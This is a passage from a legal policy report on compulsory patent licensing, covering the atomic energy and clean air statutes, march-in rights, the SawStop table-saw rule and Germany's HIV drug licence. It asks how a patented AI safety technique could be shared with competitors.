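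Indispensability would be difficult to prove even against a dominant developer. Competitors can sell models without the method, and they can try to achieve the same result another way. The method might become indispensable if the law required a level of protection that no other technique could reach, or if large customers refused to buy anything less safe. Because competitors can sell models without the method, the developer's refusal to license it is also unlikely to eliminate competition. A rival with weaker safeguards may even gain customers, because its model costs less to run or refuses fewer requests.

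The new-product requirement is easier to meet. After the Microsoft case, a competitor could argue that the refusal limits technical development by keeping safer models off the market, but it would need evidence that customers want them.

The developer would also have a stronger justification than Microsoft had. It could cite the risk from attackers, although the Commission might respond by strictly limiting who may see the method. The developer's argument about incentives would be stronger too. Microsoft had to explain how other software should communicate with Windows, but it kept the code that made its servers work. With an AI safeguard, a rival would need the training data and settings that make it work, and could use them to copy the safeguard itself. The Microsoft order was designed to avoid such copying. Because the method might be a real innovation, the developer could probably also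 charge more for it than Microsoft could for its protocols.

Competition law is poorly suited to improving safety because it tests for harm to competition. Suppose one of five fiercely competing developers has a safeguard that would prevent half of the cyberattacks carried out with AI models. Its refusal to share the safeguard probably breaks no competition rule, however many attacks follow. A dominant developer's refusal might be unlawful even if the safeguard prevents very little harm, provided that customers insist on it.

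Microsoft had to supply the information to any company interested in making server software, but those companies did not have to use it. An AI developer that obtained a safeguard this way could likewise leave it out of its models. A competitor would also struggle to request a method it had never heard of. Sun could see that Windows servers exchanged messages it did not understand, but a competitor examining a finished AI model might be unable to tell which training method made it refuse dangerous requests.

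The procedure is also slow. Nine years passed between Sun's letter to Microsoft and the terms the Commission accepted. AI developers release new models every few months, so a safeguard could be obsolete long before a rival received it. The Commission can order temporary measures when a case is urgent because of serious and irreparable damage to competition, but not because of a danger to the public alone.

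## American statutes that allow compelled licences, from nuclear power to clean air

Congress can pass a statute that requires a company to share a technique because sharing it would prevent injuries. Under competition law, that reason alone is not enough. In a few fields, Congress has given officials power over patents for public purposes. The Atomic Energy Act covered a dangerous technology that only a few companies knew how to build, and the Clean Air Act covers equipment that companies need to comply with a safety rule. Agencies have barely used the licensing power in either law, but they have often used a more general power that lets the government use patented inventions for its own work and pay for them later.

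### Nuclear patents after 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear technology a government monopoly. It revoked all patents useful only for producing fissionable material, the fuel for reactors and bombs, compensated their owners, and banned new ones. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme, also bought patents. In 1953 it awarded Enrico Fermi and his colleagues $300,000 for their patented neutron-slowing method, which reactors depended on, according to *Slow Neutrons*.

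The 1946 Act provided compulsory licences for patents that remained in private hands. The Commission had to declare a patent "affected with the public interest" if the invention was essential to using fissionable material and licensing it was necessary for the Act's purposes. Every company with a Commission permit to do the relevant work then gained the right to use the invention.

In 1954 Congress opened the nuclear industry to private companies and allowed nuclear patents again, except on weapons. A few companies had learned the business as government contractors, and some members of Congress feared they would use patents to keep others out. Congressman Chet Holifield warned that they could exclude the rest of American industry "unless they paid through the nose in the form of royalties", as *Public Patent Powers* recounts. Two of his colleagues called compulsory licensing "socialism run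 rampant". The House removed the compulsory licensing provision, the Senate restored it for ten years, and the two chambers compromised on five.

### How section 153 worked

The resulting section 153, in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*, gave companies two ways to obtain a licence. In the first, the Commission offered the patent owner a hearing and then declared the patent affected with the public interest. To do so, it had to find that the invention was of "primary importance" to atomic energy and that licensing it was of primary importance to the Act's purposes. Anyone could then apply for a licence.

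A company that held or had applied for a Commission permit could request a licence without waiting for a declaration. It had to explain how it would use the invention, what it had done to get a licence from the owner, and how its work would suffer without one. The Commission had 30 days to send this information to the owner and 60 days to hold a hearing. After the hearing, it had to grant the licence if it found that the invention, the licence and the applicant's work were each of primary importance, and that the owner had refused reasonable terms.

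The patent owner was entitled to a reasonable royalty, which the Commission set if the two sides could not agree. Courts could not issue an injunction against a company for doing what its licence allowed, so the company could build a reactor knowing that no judge would shut it down over that patent. A rival that relies on a court to refuse an injunction under *eBay* cannot be sure of the outcome when it starts building.

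But the licence did not include know-how. Holifield himself observed in 1964 that some companies could not compete with General Electric and Westinghouse because they lacked the necessary background.

### Two requests for nuclear licences

In 1964 the Commission told Congress that it had never used section 153 and regarded it as a reserve power. Picker, a medical equipment manufacturer, asked for a licence in 1969. It had developed a gamma camera, which takes pictures of a radioactive substance inside a patient's body to help doctors find brain tumours and thyroid disease. Hal Anger, a University of California scientist, held a patent on this kind of camera, which he had invented in Commission-funded research.

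Anger had licensed his patent exclusively to Nuclear-Chicago, which paid him $750 per camera. The two sued Picker for infringement. Nuclear-Chicago offered Picker a licence, but at a royalty of $7,500 on a camera that sold for about $50,000. Picker argued that Americans had paid for the research and should benefit from competition. It also said that its camera had introduced useful features, such as the ability to study two radioactive substances at once.

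The Commission once had an easier way to help Picker. From 1959 it held an exclusive licence to Anger's patent and could let other manufacturers use the invention free of charge. In 1962 it gave up this right and kept only a licence for government purposes. Another competitor challenged that decision in court. Bauer (1973), in *Nuclear Data, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*, refused to rule for the Commission without more evidence of its reasons. He noted that if the Commission had kept the right, the competitor could have obtained a free licence without satisfying the "rigid requirements" of section 153.

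Hewlett-Packard made a second request in 1975. It sold a detector that used radioactive nickel to find traces of pesticides, and it faced an injunction under a patent held by its competitor Tracor. Hewlett-Packard offered $40 per detector, which it said was the established royalty, but Tracor rejected the offer as too low.

It is unclear whether either request produced a licence. *Public Patent Powers* concludes that agencies apparently never ordered one, but mentions congressional testimony from 2001 suggesting that they may have used the procedure twice. The testimony might refer to these two requests. The Commission argued in 1969 that the power's existence alone could discourage owners from refusing reasonable royalties. That may be true of disputes that never became public, but the power evidently did not deter Nuclear-Chicago or Tracor.

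Congress extended section 153 four times, but the last extension covers only patents that inventors applied for before 1 September 1979. Patents then lasted 17 years from the date of grant, so almost all the patents it covers have expired. A rare exception could be a patent that the government delayed for decades on national security grounds. The power has therefore probably lapsed in practice, although the section remains in the statute book.

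### The conditions of section 308 of the Clean Air Act

In 1970, a year after the Justice Department sued the carmakers over smog controls, Congress prepared much stricter limits on air pollution. It worried that a company might gain a monopoly by owning the only practical way to meet the limits. The Senate's bill would have forced owners to share trade secrets and know-how as well as patents. Arbitrators would have set the royalty if the parties disagreed, and an owner could have cancelled the licence of a company that passed its secrets to others.

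The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare feared that this would discourage inventors, and saw no reason to assume that they would refuse to license or sell their pollution controls. The House bill had no equivalent provision, and the compromise between the two chambers left out trade secrets and know-how. Congress considered making companies share secret techniques that protect public health, but decided against it.

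The final provision, section 308, appears in the U.S. Code as *Mandatory licensing* (2018). It allows a compelled licence only when a company needs a patented invention to comply with federal standards for new industrial plants, hazardous air pollutants or new motor vehicles. The patent must be one "being used or intended for public or commercial use", and the invention must not be reasonably available in another way. The company must also have no reasonable alternative, and the invention's unavailability must threaten to reduce competition substantially or create a monopoly.

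The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waited until 1994 to publish detailed rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory Patent Licenses* (1994). A request passes through several hands:

| Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|
| The company that must meet the standard | Sends the EPA a copy of the patent, evidence on every condition, details of its negotiations with the owner and a proposed licence |
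| The EPA | Decides whether the company meets every condition and whether to apply to the Attorney General |
| The Attorney General | Decides whether to certify the case to a federal court |
| A federal judge | Holds a hearing, decides whether to order a licence and sets reasonable terms |

The EPA can also start the process without a petition. But the company cannot go directly to court, and none of the three decision-makers has to help it even if it meets every condition. Each patent requires a separate application, even when several patents protect the same device. The licence must be non-exclusive and last only as long as the company needs it to comply.

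The owner must receive adequate payment that reflects the licence's economic value. The amount could be contentious, as Microsoft's royalties were in Europe. If a factory would have to close without a device, access to the device is worth a great deal to the factory, even if the device is a small technical advance. The Code of Federal Regulations does not specify whether the royalty should be based on the value of access or the value of the technical advance.

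### Idle patents and the competition requirement

The requirement that a patent be in use or intended for use may exclude an invention whose owner is deliberately keeping it off the market. Congress did not specify whose intention counts, so a company seeking a licence could argue that its own plans are enough. But every such company intends to use the invention, so the requirement would then exclude nothing. A court might well conclude that Congress meant the owner's use or plans.

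Congress considered a more clearly worded provision when it was preparing the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975. It would have allowed compelled licences on technology for meeting fuel-economy and other car standards when the owner was not making significant use of its patent and a licence could substantially increase competition. The final act did not include the provision.

The competition requirement can prevent compelled licensing of a patent that is in use. Suppose 40 factories make the same chemical, and one of them owns the only filter that meets a new pollution standard. If it refuses to license the filter to the other 39, most of the industry may have to close, which would clearly threaten competition. But if it licenses 38 and refuses only one, the market will hardly change. The excluded factory probably could not get a compelled licence, whether it had to close or kept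 polluting illegally.

*Public Patent Powers* reports that neither the EPA nor the Justice Department has requested a licence under section 308, and cites another scholar's view that the EPA has overlooked even obvious opportunities. One possible explanation is that owners generally sell their equipment, as the health department said in 1970, and a company that can buy a device at a fair price doesn't need a licence to make it.

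Another possibility is that regulators avoid setting standards that depend on a single patent. *Compulsory Patent Licenses and Environmental Protection*, a 1993 comment in the Tulane Environmental Law Journal, explains that the EPA often has to consider whether technology is "available" before setting a standard. If a patent makes the best device unavailable and the EPA therefore sets a weaker standard, nobody needs a licence to comply. The comment argues that the EPA should ignore patents when it assesses availability, because section 308 offers a way around them. That would allow stricter standards, but companies would take a risk by relying on a procedure that nobody had successfully used.

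### March-in rights on federally funded inventions

Agencies have broader powers over inventions that the government helped pay for. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 and later policy, universities and companies can usually patent what they invent with federal money. The agency that funded the work keeps a march-in right to make the owner license the patent to others on reasonable terms.

An agency can exercise march-in rights if the owner has failed to take effective steps to put the invention to practical use, if a licence is necessary to meet health or safety needs, if a licence is necessary to satisfy requirements for public use in federal regulations, or if the invention's users have broken the rules on manufacturing in the United States. The safety ground does not require any threat to competition. A licence ordered on health or safety grounds can take effect while the owner appeals,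 but one ordered because of non-use has to wait until the appeal is over.

At the time of the survey in *Public Patent Powers*, no agency had ordered a march-in licence. Most petitions had gone to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and it had refused them all. Two of them concerned shortages. In 1997 the NIH refused a petition from CellPro, partly because a court was already letting the company sell its infringing device until regulators approved an alternative. In 2010 the NIH refused to license another manufacturer to make Fabrazyme, a drug for a rare inherited disease, because approval of the new version would take too long. A licence is less useful in an emergency if the recipient still has to develop and test a product.

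The other petitions were about high prices. The prostate cancer drug Xtandi had a wholesale price of $130 per capsule in the United States in 2022, more than six times the price in Japan. The NIH refused to act because the drug was widely available, and the health department upheld that decision in February 2024. Under draft guidance from December 2023, agencies could consider price but did not have to.

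The NIH's reasoning would also make it harder to get a compelled licence for a safeguard that a company uses but refuses to share. Suppose a university develops a safeguard with a federal grant and licenses it exclusively to one AI company. The company could argue that the public can already benefit by using its model. A rival would have to persuade the agency that users of other models also needed protection and that a licence would help them soon enough.

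In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick accused Harvard University of breaking its obligations on federally funded inventions and said his department would begin the march-in process. The threat came during a wider conflict between the Trump administration and the university, so it is not good evidence that agencies have become more willing to help companies obtain a withheld invention.

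Nine other laws let agencies go further and require public dedication, which allows anyone to use an invention free of charge. Several fund safety research, including research on consumer products, motor vehicles and coal mines. Large companies that accept this money may have to give up exclusive rights, but the laws generally exempt small businesses and non-profits, and agencies can often waive the requirement. None of the nine covers AI safety research specifically. Congress could make public dedication a condition of future grants for that research, and companies would know about it before accepting the money.

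### Government use and the 2001 anthrax drug

Under section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, the government can use any invention covered by an American patent for its own purposes without the owner's permission, so it does not need a march-in right. The owner cannot obtain an injunction but can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation". Congress passed the original law in 1910 to help patent owners, because the government's legal immunity had prevented them from suing it for infringement.

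In 1918 Congress extended this protection to government contractors, who had worried during the First World War that patent suits would stop them from supplying the military. Agencies now authorise contractors to use patented inventions in most larger contracts, and the government usually pays any compensation. Patent owners have brought claims over warships, ammunition and mail-sorting equipment. In the 1960s the Defense Department used the law to buy patented drugs from unlicensed suppliers at lower prices.

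Even the threat of using section 1498 can change a negotiation. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The government wanted a large stockpile of ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic that Bayer sold under patent as Cipro. Health Secretary Tommy Thompson threatened to turn to generic manufacturers unless Bayer reduced its price. In October Bayer agreed to supply 100 million tablets for 95 cents each, down from the $1.77 the government had been paying. The government saved $82 million on the order without a lawsuit or a compulsory licence.

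The threat was credible because other manufacturers knew how to make ciprofloxacin. Such a threat would be less effective against the owner of an AI safeguard that other companies did not know how to build, because section 1498 does not force an owner to supply know-how.

The use must also be by or for the government, and contractors and patent owners sometimes disagree about what that includes. Moderna made COVID-19 vaccines under federal contracts, and Arbutus sued it for patent infringement. The government argued that section 1498 protected Moderna. The two companies disputed whether vaccines intended for private individuals were made for the government.

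If a federal agency hired a developer to build an AI model and authorised it to use a rival's patented safeguard, the rival could seek payment but could not stop the work. The developer would probably infringe the patent if it then sold the same model to the public. A government programme to buy safer models for hospitals or power companies would be closer to the dispute over Moderna's vaccines.

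### Which of these powers could apply to an AI safety technique

*Public Patent Powers* found that, as of October 2022, 113 provisions in 68 federal laws gave agencies express power over patents. Forty let the government obtain a licence, 40 let it obtain the patent itself, 26 let it authorise others to use an invention, and seven regulated how owners exercise their rights. Congress has therefore been much more willing to secure inventions for the government than to make companies share them with competitors. Apart from wartime measures and government contracts, the survey found compulsory licensing only for federally funded inventions, atomic energy and clean air.

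Of these powers, section 1498 is the most likely to apply to a patented AI safety technique today, but only when a developer uses the technique for the government. March-in rights would apply if federal money had helped pay for the invention. No law in the survey lets an AI company demand a licence to use a rival's privately funded safeguard in a commercial product. Section 308 would be a useful model for such a law, but it depends on a standard that companies must meet, and the United States has no general federal standard for AI safeguards.

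These powers all concern patents, so a developer can generally avoid them by keeping its method secret. The government can also require secrecy. Defence agencies can order the Patent Office not to publish an application that might harm national security, and 6,057 such orders were in effect at the end of the 2022 fiscal year. An order could prevent competitors from learning about a defence against AI-assisted cyberattacks even if its inventor wanted to publish it.

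The survey leaves out the Defense Production Act of 1950 because that law does not mention patents. The act allows the president to control the distribution of materials and to require companies to prioritise contracts needed for national defence. *Public Patent Powers* notes that an order to manufacture something could in effect require a company to infringe a patent. The act gives companies some protection from liability for obeying such orders.

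In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering powers to require reports on the training and safety testing of the most powerful AI models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He wanted to remove those restrictions, not to make Anthropic share its safety techniques with competitors.

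Using the Defense Production Act to spread a secret safeguard would require a broader reading of it. The act's definition of materials covers technical information only if it is "ancillary to the use" of a product. Instructions for operating a safety filter might qualify. The training method and data that another company would need to build its own filter fit the definition less easily, and a developer would probably challenge an order to hand them over. The act's main powers also expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

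## SawStop and a safety rule that depends on one firm's patents

Under the Clean Air Act, a company that needs a patented device to meet a pollution standard can, at least in theory, get a licence to use it. American consumer safety law has no similar provision. This mattered when the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that sets safety standards for household products, proposed requiring a finger-saving device on every new table saw, because one company, SawStop, held more than 100 related patents. The CPSC worked on the rule for almost 14 years and withdrew it in August 2025 without settling who could use those patents or at what price.

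### How the saw detects a finger

A table saw has a motor-driven circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it by hand. SawStop's system puts a weak electrical signal on the blade. Touching dry wood doesn't change the signal, but touching a finger does, and that change triggers a brake that slams a block of aluminium into the blade. The blade's momentum then carries it below the table.

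Salon's *Power tool industry too powerful to regulate?* (2013) describes a demonstration that used a hot dog in place of a finger, in which the blade stopped in about three thousandths of a second. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 3 millimetres in that time, so an accident that might have severed a finger usually leaves a small cut. The CPSC's rule would have allowed a cut of at most 3.5 millimetres at that speed.

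The brake tends to ruin the blade, so after each activation the user has to buy a new cartridge for about $95 and often a new blade for $30 to $90. SawStop estimates that the brake activates about once in nine years of use. Wet wood and metal can also trigger it, so the saw lets users switch the system off temporarily.

Other companies have found different ways to move the blade. Bosch's Reaxx saw used a small explosive charge to push the blade below the table undamaged. The Austrian manufacturer Felder uses electromagnets. Its system reacts before the hand reaches the blade, but it is available only on a saw that costs more than $25,000.

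### Injuries, costs and benefits

CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimated that table saw blades cause 49,176 injuries a year that need medical treatment, at a total cost of $3.97 billion. Amputations make up about 9% of the injuries but 55% of the cost. Most of the total is pain and suffering, which the agency valued using jury awards. It then compared the harm that a device would prevent over a saw's life with the cost of adding it:

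| Type of saw | Expected life | Injury costs avoided per saw | Cost per saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench (light and portable) | 10 years | $3,153 | $338–$1,210 |
| Contractor (larger, for home workshops) | 17 years | $5,175 | $531–$1,376 |
| Cabinet (heaviest) | 24 years | $11,579 | $576–$1,276 |

The costs include replacement parts and the loss to people who would no longer buy a saw at the higher price. The CPSC put the rule's total cost at $208 million to $401 million a year and its net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. The agency overstated the net benefit because it assumed that the devices would prevent 90% of injury costs, as in the table, but did the calculation as if they prevented all of them. At 90%, the net benefit is still about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion.

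A more serious doubt is that the blade guards on new saws may already prevent much of the harm, in which case the device would add less. Since 2010 a voluntary industry standard has called for an improved removable guard, and the CPSC's own study of injuries in 2017 found that the risk was about seven times as high on saws without one. The agency gave more weight to the long-term trend. Emergency rooms treated about 30,000 blade injuries in 2010 and again in 2021, although saws with the new guards had replaced many older ones. Users often remove the guards to see the cut better. But the CPSC conceded that if the 2017 study was right, the rule's costs might slightly exceed its benefits.

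### Why manufacturers did not license the device

Stephen Gass, a physicist, patent lawyer and hobby woodworker, invented the system in 1999. He and his partners began showing a prototype to manufacturers in August 2000, according to Patterson Belknap's *Divided Fourth Circuit Panel Slices Up* (2015). Ryobi nearly signed a licence in 2002. Hackaday (2017) reports that Ryobi would have paid 3% of the wholesale price of each saw with the device, rising to 8% if the rest of the industry adopted it. On a saw that wholesales for $200, the royalty would have been $6, rising to $16. The CPSC later estimated that the extra parts would cost $58 to $74 per saw, so on a cheap saw the royalty would have cost less than the parts.

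According to Pro Remodeler's *SawStop Antitrust Lawsuit Gets Supreme Court Boost*, the manufacturers called the technology "commercially unproven" and the royalty unreasonable. Gass thought they were more worried about lawsuits. After he presented at a conference in 2001, a lawyer for Black & Decker discussed a hypothetical case about the device. Gass took this to mean that if the industry adopted the device, injured customers could call any saw without it defective. A company would then face claims over the cheap models it had not redesigned.

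Manufacturers that refused the device could still be held liable for injuries. Carlos Osorio, who injured his hand on a Ryobi saw without it, sued the manufacturer and won. His lawyers used figures showing that more than 70% of users removed the saw's style of guard and never put it back, according to Fine Woodworking's *Defense Outgunned in Osorio Table Saw Lawsuit* (2010).

SawStop later accused the manufacturers of agreeing to boycott the device, much as the Justice Department had accused the carmakers over smog controls. In an antitrust suit filed in February 2014, it alleged that several companies broke off or stalled licence talks after an industry meeting. In September 2015 an appeals court let the boycott claim go ahead but dismissed a claim that the companies had corrupted the setting of safety standards, according to Justia's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2015). In 2018 Judge Agee,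 writing for the same court, upheld a later ruling that SawStop had sued too late, so no court decided whether the boycott took place.

Gass and his partners failed to sell licences, so they began selling their own saws in 2004. By then they had also petitioned the CPSC to require a system of this kind on all table saws. Their competitors say that SawStop itself went on to refuse licences. ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* quotes Stanley Black & Decker's claim that SawStop had repeatedly turned down another manufacturer, Grizzly, since 2002, and turned down Stanley, Bosch and Ryobi in 2009 because it feared losing sales.

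Stanley was one of the companies SawStop had sued, so its account deserves the same caution as SawStop's. But such a change is plausible, because an inventor without a factory earns money only when others use the invention, while a company that sells its own saws may lose a customer each time a licensee gains one.

### The exclusion of Bosch's saw

Bosch, Stanley and two other members of the Power Tool Institute, the industry's trade group, had set up a joint venture to develop alternatives to SawStop's system. In July 2015 SawStop complained to the International Trade Commission that Bosch's Reaxx saw infringed its patents. In January 2017 the Commission found that Bosch had infringed two of them and barred it from importing or selling the saw in the United States.

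In CPSC tests, SawStop's saw had cut 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres into an artificial finger and Bosch's 1.8 to 2.5, so the order removed a product that protected users about as well as SawStop's. Bosch could not point to a shortage like the one that had led the Trade Commission to allow imports of infringing hospital beds, because anyone who wanted a saw with this protection could buy one from SawStop.

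### A mandate without a licence

In May 2017, less than four months after the order against Bosch, the CPSC proposed requiring this kind of protection on all table saws. It published a revised proposal in November 2023. Both versions limited the depth of the cut and let manufacturers choose the technology. The agency argued that this would encourage new designs and gave Felder's system as an example.

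The Consumer Product Safety Commission admitted that a single supplier dominated the market for these safety devices. Some commenters wanted it to provide an open licence, but it replied that it had no authority to license patents or control prices. Its proposed rule would instead have given manufacturers 36 months to comply, rather than the usual maximum of 180 days, partly so that they could negotiate licences.

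A mandate would have weakened saw manufacturers' position in licence negotiations with SawStop. Suppose a manufacturer earns $40 on each saw it sells without the safety device and would earn $50 with it, before paying a royalty. Without a mandate, it would pay at most $10 for a licence, because it could keep selling the old model. A mandate would take the old model off the market and leave the manufacturer earning nothing without a licence, so it might pay almost $50, nearly five times as much for the same device.

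The CPSC left royalties out of its cost estimate because they transfer money between companies and use up no resources. This is standard economics, but it omits the cost that most worried manufacturers. The agency said it could not estimate the royalty. A royalty of $50 a saw would bring SawStop about $27 million a year on the 540,000 saws that the CPSC expected manufacturers to sell under its lower cost estimate.

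Seven of the 23 companies that supplied table saws to the American market were small businesses. The CPSC expected most of them to need a licence from a competitor and to leave the market if they could not get one on acceptable terms. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) called the agency's small-business analysis deficient. The office had earlier suggested letting manufacturers keep selling ordinary saws if they also sold a model with the safety device. That would have kept cheap saws available, but every manufacturer would still have needed access to the technology.

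In October 2023 the commissioners voted three to one to approve the revised proposal. Peter Feldman, who voted against it, warned in a statement attached to CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023) that the agency might create a monopoly, since it did not know the status of most of SawStop's patents or whether the company would license them. Richard Trumka, who voted in favour, thought that the large manufacturers might already have rights to suitable technology through their joint venture. He objected to the three-year wait, during which he expected 150,000 more injuries. Twenty years after SawStop's petition, the agency still did not know who was allowed to use the device, and both men wrote to the companies to ask about patents and licences.

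Trumka was right that delay did harm. Table saws without the device started at about $129, while SawStop's cheapest model cost $900, so most buyers were unlikely to pay the difference voluntarily.

### The offer of one patent

In February 2024, SawStop, by then part of the German group TTS Tooltechnic Systems, tried to answer the monopoly objection by promising to dedicate US patent 9,724,840 to the public on the day the rule took effect. SawStop's opponents had identified that patent as their main obstacle (Yaniz, in *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule*).

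The timing undermined the offer. The CPSC expected manufacturers to need one to three years to redesign a saw, and even making and testing a prototype can infringe a patent. A company that waited until the effective date to start work could have been without a legal saw for that long, while SawStop already had a full range. Pro Tool Reviews' *SawStop to Release 840 Patent to the Public* reports that Howard had no definite answer when reporters asked what would happen in the meantime.

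The offer also covered only one patent. In May 2024 SawStop sued Felder for infringing three others. The CPSC had presented Felder's system as evidence of competition. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) contrasted the lawsuit with Howard's testimony that "We are not a gatekeeper". Howard had declined to commit to licensing the rest of SawStop's patents on fair terms. The two commissioners concluded that the rule would cost consumers substantially more than SawStop had led the agency to believe.

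Representatives Marie Gluesenkamp Perez and Jeff Duncan had proposed a different solution in April, a bill that would have prohibited any such rule until at least five years after the relevant patents expired or entered the public domain. This would have given competitors time to redesign their saws and prevented SawStop from profiting from a mandate. But a patent with eight years left would have delayed the rule by 13 years unless its owner gave it up.

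President Trump removed the CPSC's three Democratic commissioners in May 2025, leaving Feldman as acting chairman with one colleague. On 20 August the agency announced that it was dropping the table saw rule and several others. In its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025), it objected to regulations that impose unnecessary costs, restrict consumer choice or give foreign competitors an unfair advantage. Consumer advocates called the decision "politics and cruelty", according to ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws*. The formal notice in the Federal Register (2025) took effect on 29 September, and the agency would have to publish a new proposal to revive the rule.

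### What a compelled licence would have changed

A compelled licence would have made little difference in the first few years. Gass was already offering licences, and although a court or agency could have settled the royalty dispute, manufacturers would still have doubted the device and feared lawsuits over their other saws. A licence would not have obliged them to use the device.

If Stanley's account is accurate, three large manufacturers wanted licences by 2009 and could not get them. A compelled licence might have brought the device to other brands years earlier. But American law gave the manufacturers no clear way to demand one.

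Bosch would have benefited most from a compulsory license. It had already designed a working saw and put it on sale, so it needed only permission to use SawStop's patents. If Bosch could have paid a royalty, buyers would have kept a second choice, and SawStop would not have had to share any know-how.

A licence on fixed terms would also have answered Feldman's main objection to the 2023 proposal, but the cheapest saws would still have become much more expensive. The CPSC's lowest estimate of the extra manufacturing cost of a bench saw was $193 without any royalty, which would raise the price of a $129 saw to $322. Estimates of redesign and retooling costs ranged from $100,000 to $700,000 per model. At $700,000, a company that sells 50,000 saws would have to recover $14 on each, while a small company that sells 1,000 would have to recover $700. Some customers would keep an old saw or use a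 more dangerous tool instead.

### Licence terms for an AI safety mandate

Suppose a government requires AI models to pass a test of how reliably they refuse to help with cyberattacks, and one developer's patented training method is the only known way to pass. If the government sets the deadline before licences are settled, rivals will have to negotiate when their only alternative is to withdraw their models. The government should therefore settle the royalty, or a formula for it, before it adopts the requirement. The draft agreement with Ryobi likewise set the higher rate in advance.

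The terms would also need to let rivals build and test models with the method before the deadline, and to cover every patent that a compliant model might infringe. A government could instead specify only the required result and hope that rivals invent other methods, as the CPSC did with table saws. But a rival that succeeds may still face a patent suit, as Felder did.

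## Germany's HIV drug licence and the European Union's crisis regulation

American law gave nobody a clear way to compel a licence for SawStop's table saw patents. Every EU country allows compelled patent licences, usually in the public interest or in an emergency. In 2017 Germany's highest civil court relied on its country's law to keep an HIV drug on sale. Since January 2026, an EU regulation has also let the European Commission grant a licence for the whole EU in certain crises. A patented AI safeguard could in principle be licensed under a national law or the EU regulation, but the licence would not include the owner's secret know-how.

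### Treaty limits on compelled licences

Most countries' licensing laws have to comply with two treaties. The older is the Paris Convention of 1883, since revised several times. Article 5A lets governments grant compulsory licences to prevent patent abuses, such as non-use. Nobody can request a licence for non-use until four years after the patent application or three years after the grant, whichever is later. The owner can defeat the request by giving a legitimate reason for not using the patent. If an AI developer applied for a patent in January 2026 and received it in January 2029, a competitor could not request a licence for non-use until January 2032.

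Article 31 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, covers compelled licences on any ground. The applicant must first have tried and failed to get a licence from the owner on reasonable commercial terms within a reasonable time. A government can waive this step in a national emergency or other extreme urgency, or for public non-commercial use. The licence must be non-exclusive, no broader or longer than its purpose requires, and mainly for supplying the home market. The owner must receive adequate payment and be able to ask a court or other higher authority to review both the licence and the amount.

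Governments may compel a licence on semiconductor technology only for public non-commercial use or to remedy anticompetitive conduct. A licence would therefore be harder to compel for a safety feature built into an AI chip than for one that runs as software.

Neither treaty requires a country to compel licences, so American law can let owners leave their patents unused.

### Merck's HIV drug and the patients who needed it

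Merck sells raltegravir, an HIV drug, as Isentress. Merck and the Japanese company Shionogi had researched this group of drugs at the same time, according to Mondaq's *German Federal Court of Justice Confirms the Compulsory License*. In 2014 Shionogi alleged that Isentress infringed its European patent (Simmons & Simmons, *German Federal Supreme Court clarifies compulsory patent license*, 2017). Merck challenged the patent and also asked Germany's Federal Patent Court for a compulsory licence.

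Section 24 of the German Patent Act, reproduced in English by the advocacy group KEI, sets two main conditions for a compulsory licence. The applicant must have tried for a reasonable time to get a licence on reasonable commercial terms, and the public interest must call for a compulsory licence. Under section 85, a court can give provisional permission if the public urgently needs it. The Federal Patent Court did so in August 2016, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the decision on 11 July 2017.

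Merck had offered to pay Shionogi a fairly low lump sum for a licence and to drop its challenge to the patent. The Federal Court of Justice accepted this as a sufficient attempt to obtain a licence. Wolters Kluwer's *Federal Supreme Court Confirms Compulsory License by Way of a Preliminary Injunction* explains that a low offer was reasonable because the European Patent Office had already narrowed the patent and a British court had held it invalid. For example, if a valid patent would be worth €30 million to a licensee but has only a one-in-five chance of surviving, €6 million is a reasonable offer.

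Although not every HIV patient needed raltegravir, the court held that a licence can be in the public interest even if only a small group relies on the drug, particularly if losing it would expose them to an extremely high risk (Wolters Kluwer's *Germany*). It had in mind babies, children under 12, pregnant women and people who were already taking the drug. The court did not set a minimum number of patients. Instead, according to EPLAW, it asked whether raltegravir had effects that other available drugs lacked, or avoided their side effects.

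According to Bird & Bird's *Federal Patent Court grants compulsory license*, the Federal Patent Court had also considered public health, not just individual patients. The small group of patients in this case could still affect public health, because a patient whose treatment fails can pass the virus on.

Shionogi also lost on urgency. Merck had been slow to apply, but the court still granted provisional permission. This fits the wording of section 85, which concerns the public's urgent need, not the applicant's. Losing the drug would have harmed patients regardless of when Merck applied.

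Before 2016 the Federal Patent Court had granted only one compulsory licence, and the Federal Court of Justice had reversed it (Simmons & Simmons' *Recent German case-law on compulsory licences and use-up periods*). Merck's licence ended in October 2017, when the European Patent Office revoked Shionogi's patent. By then, the provisional permission had kept Isentress on the German market for more than 13 months while the patent's validity was in doubt.

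### The refusal in the alirocumab case

Sanofi sought the same kind of permission for Praluent, a brand of the cholesterol drug alirocumab. The drug is an antibody that blocks PCSK9, a protein that keeps cholesterol levels high. Amgen held a patent on antibodies of this type. The Federal Patent Court refused Sanofi's request in September 2018, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the refusal on 4 June 2019 (Taylor Wessing's *No compulsory licence for Sanofi's Praluent in Germany* (2019)).

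Sanofi had not tried hard enough to get a voluntary licence. According to Bird & Bird's *German Federal Patent Court denies request for preliminary grant of compulsory license*, it approached Amgen late, offered a very low rate, and went to court about three weeks after sending the offer. Legal Patent adds that Amgen had not refused a licence in principle and that Sanofi was slow to respond to Amgen's reply.

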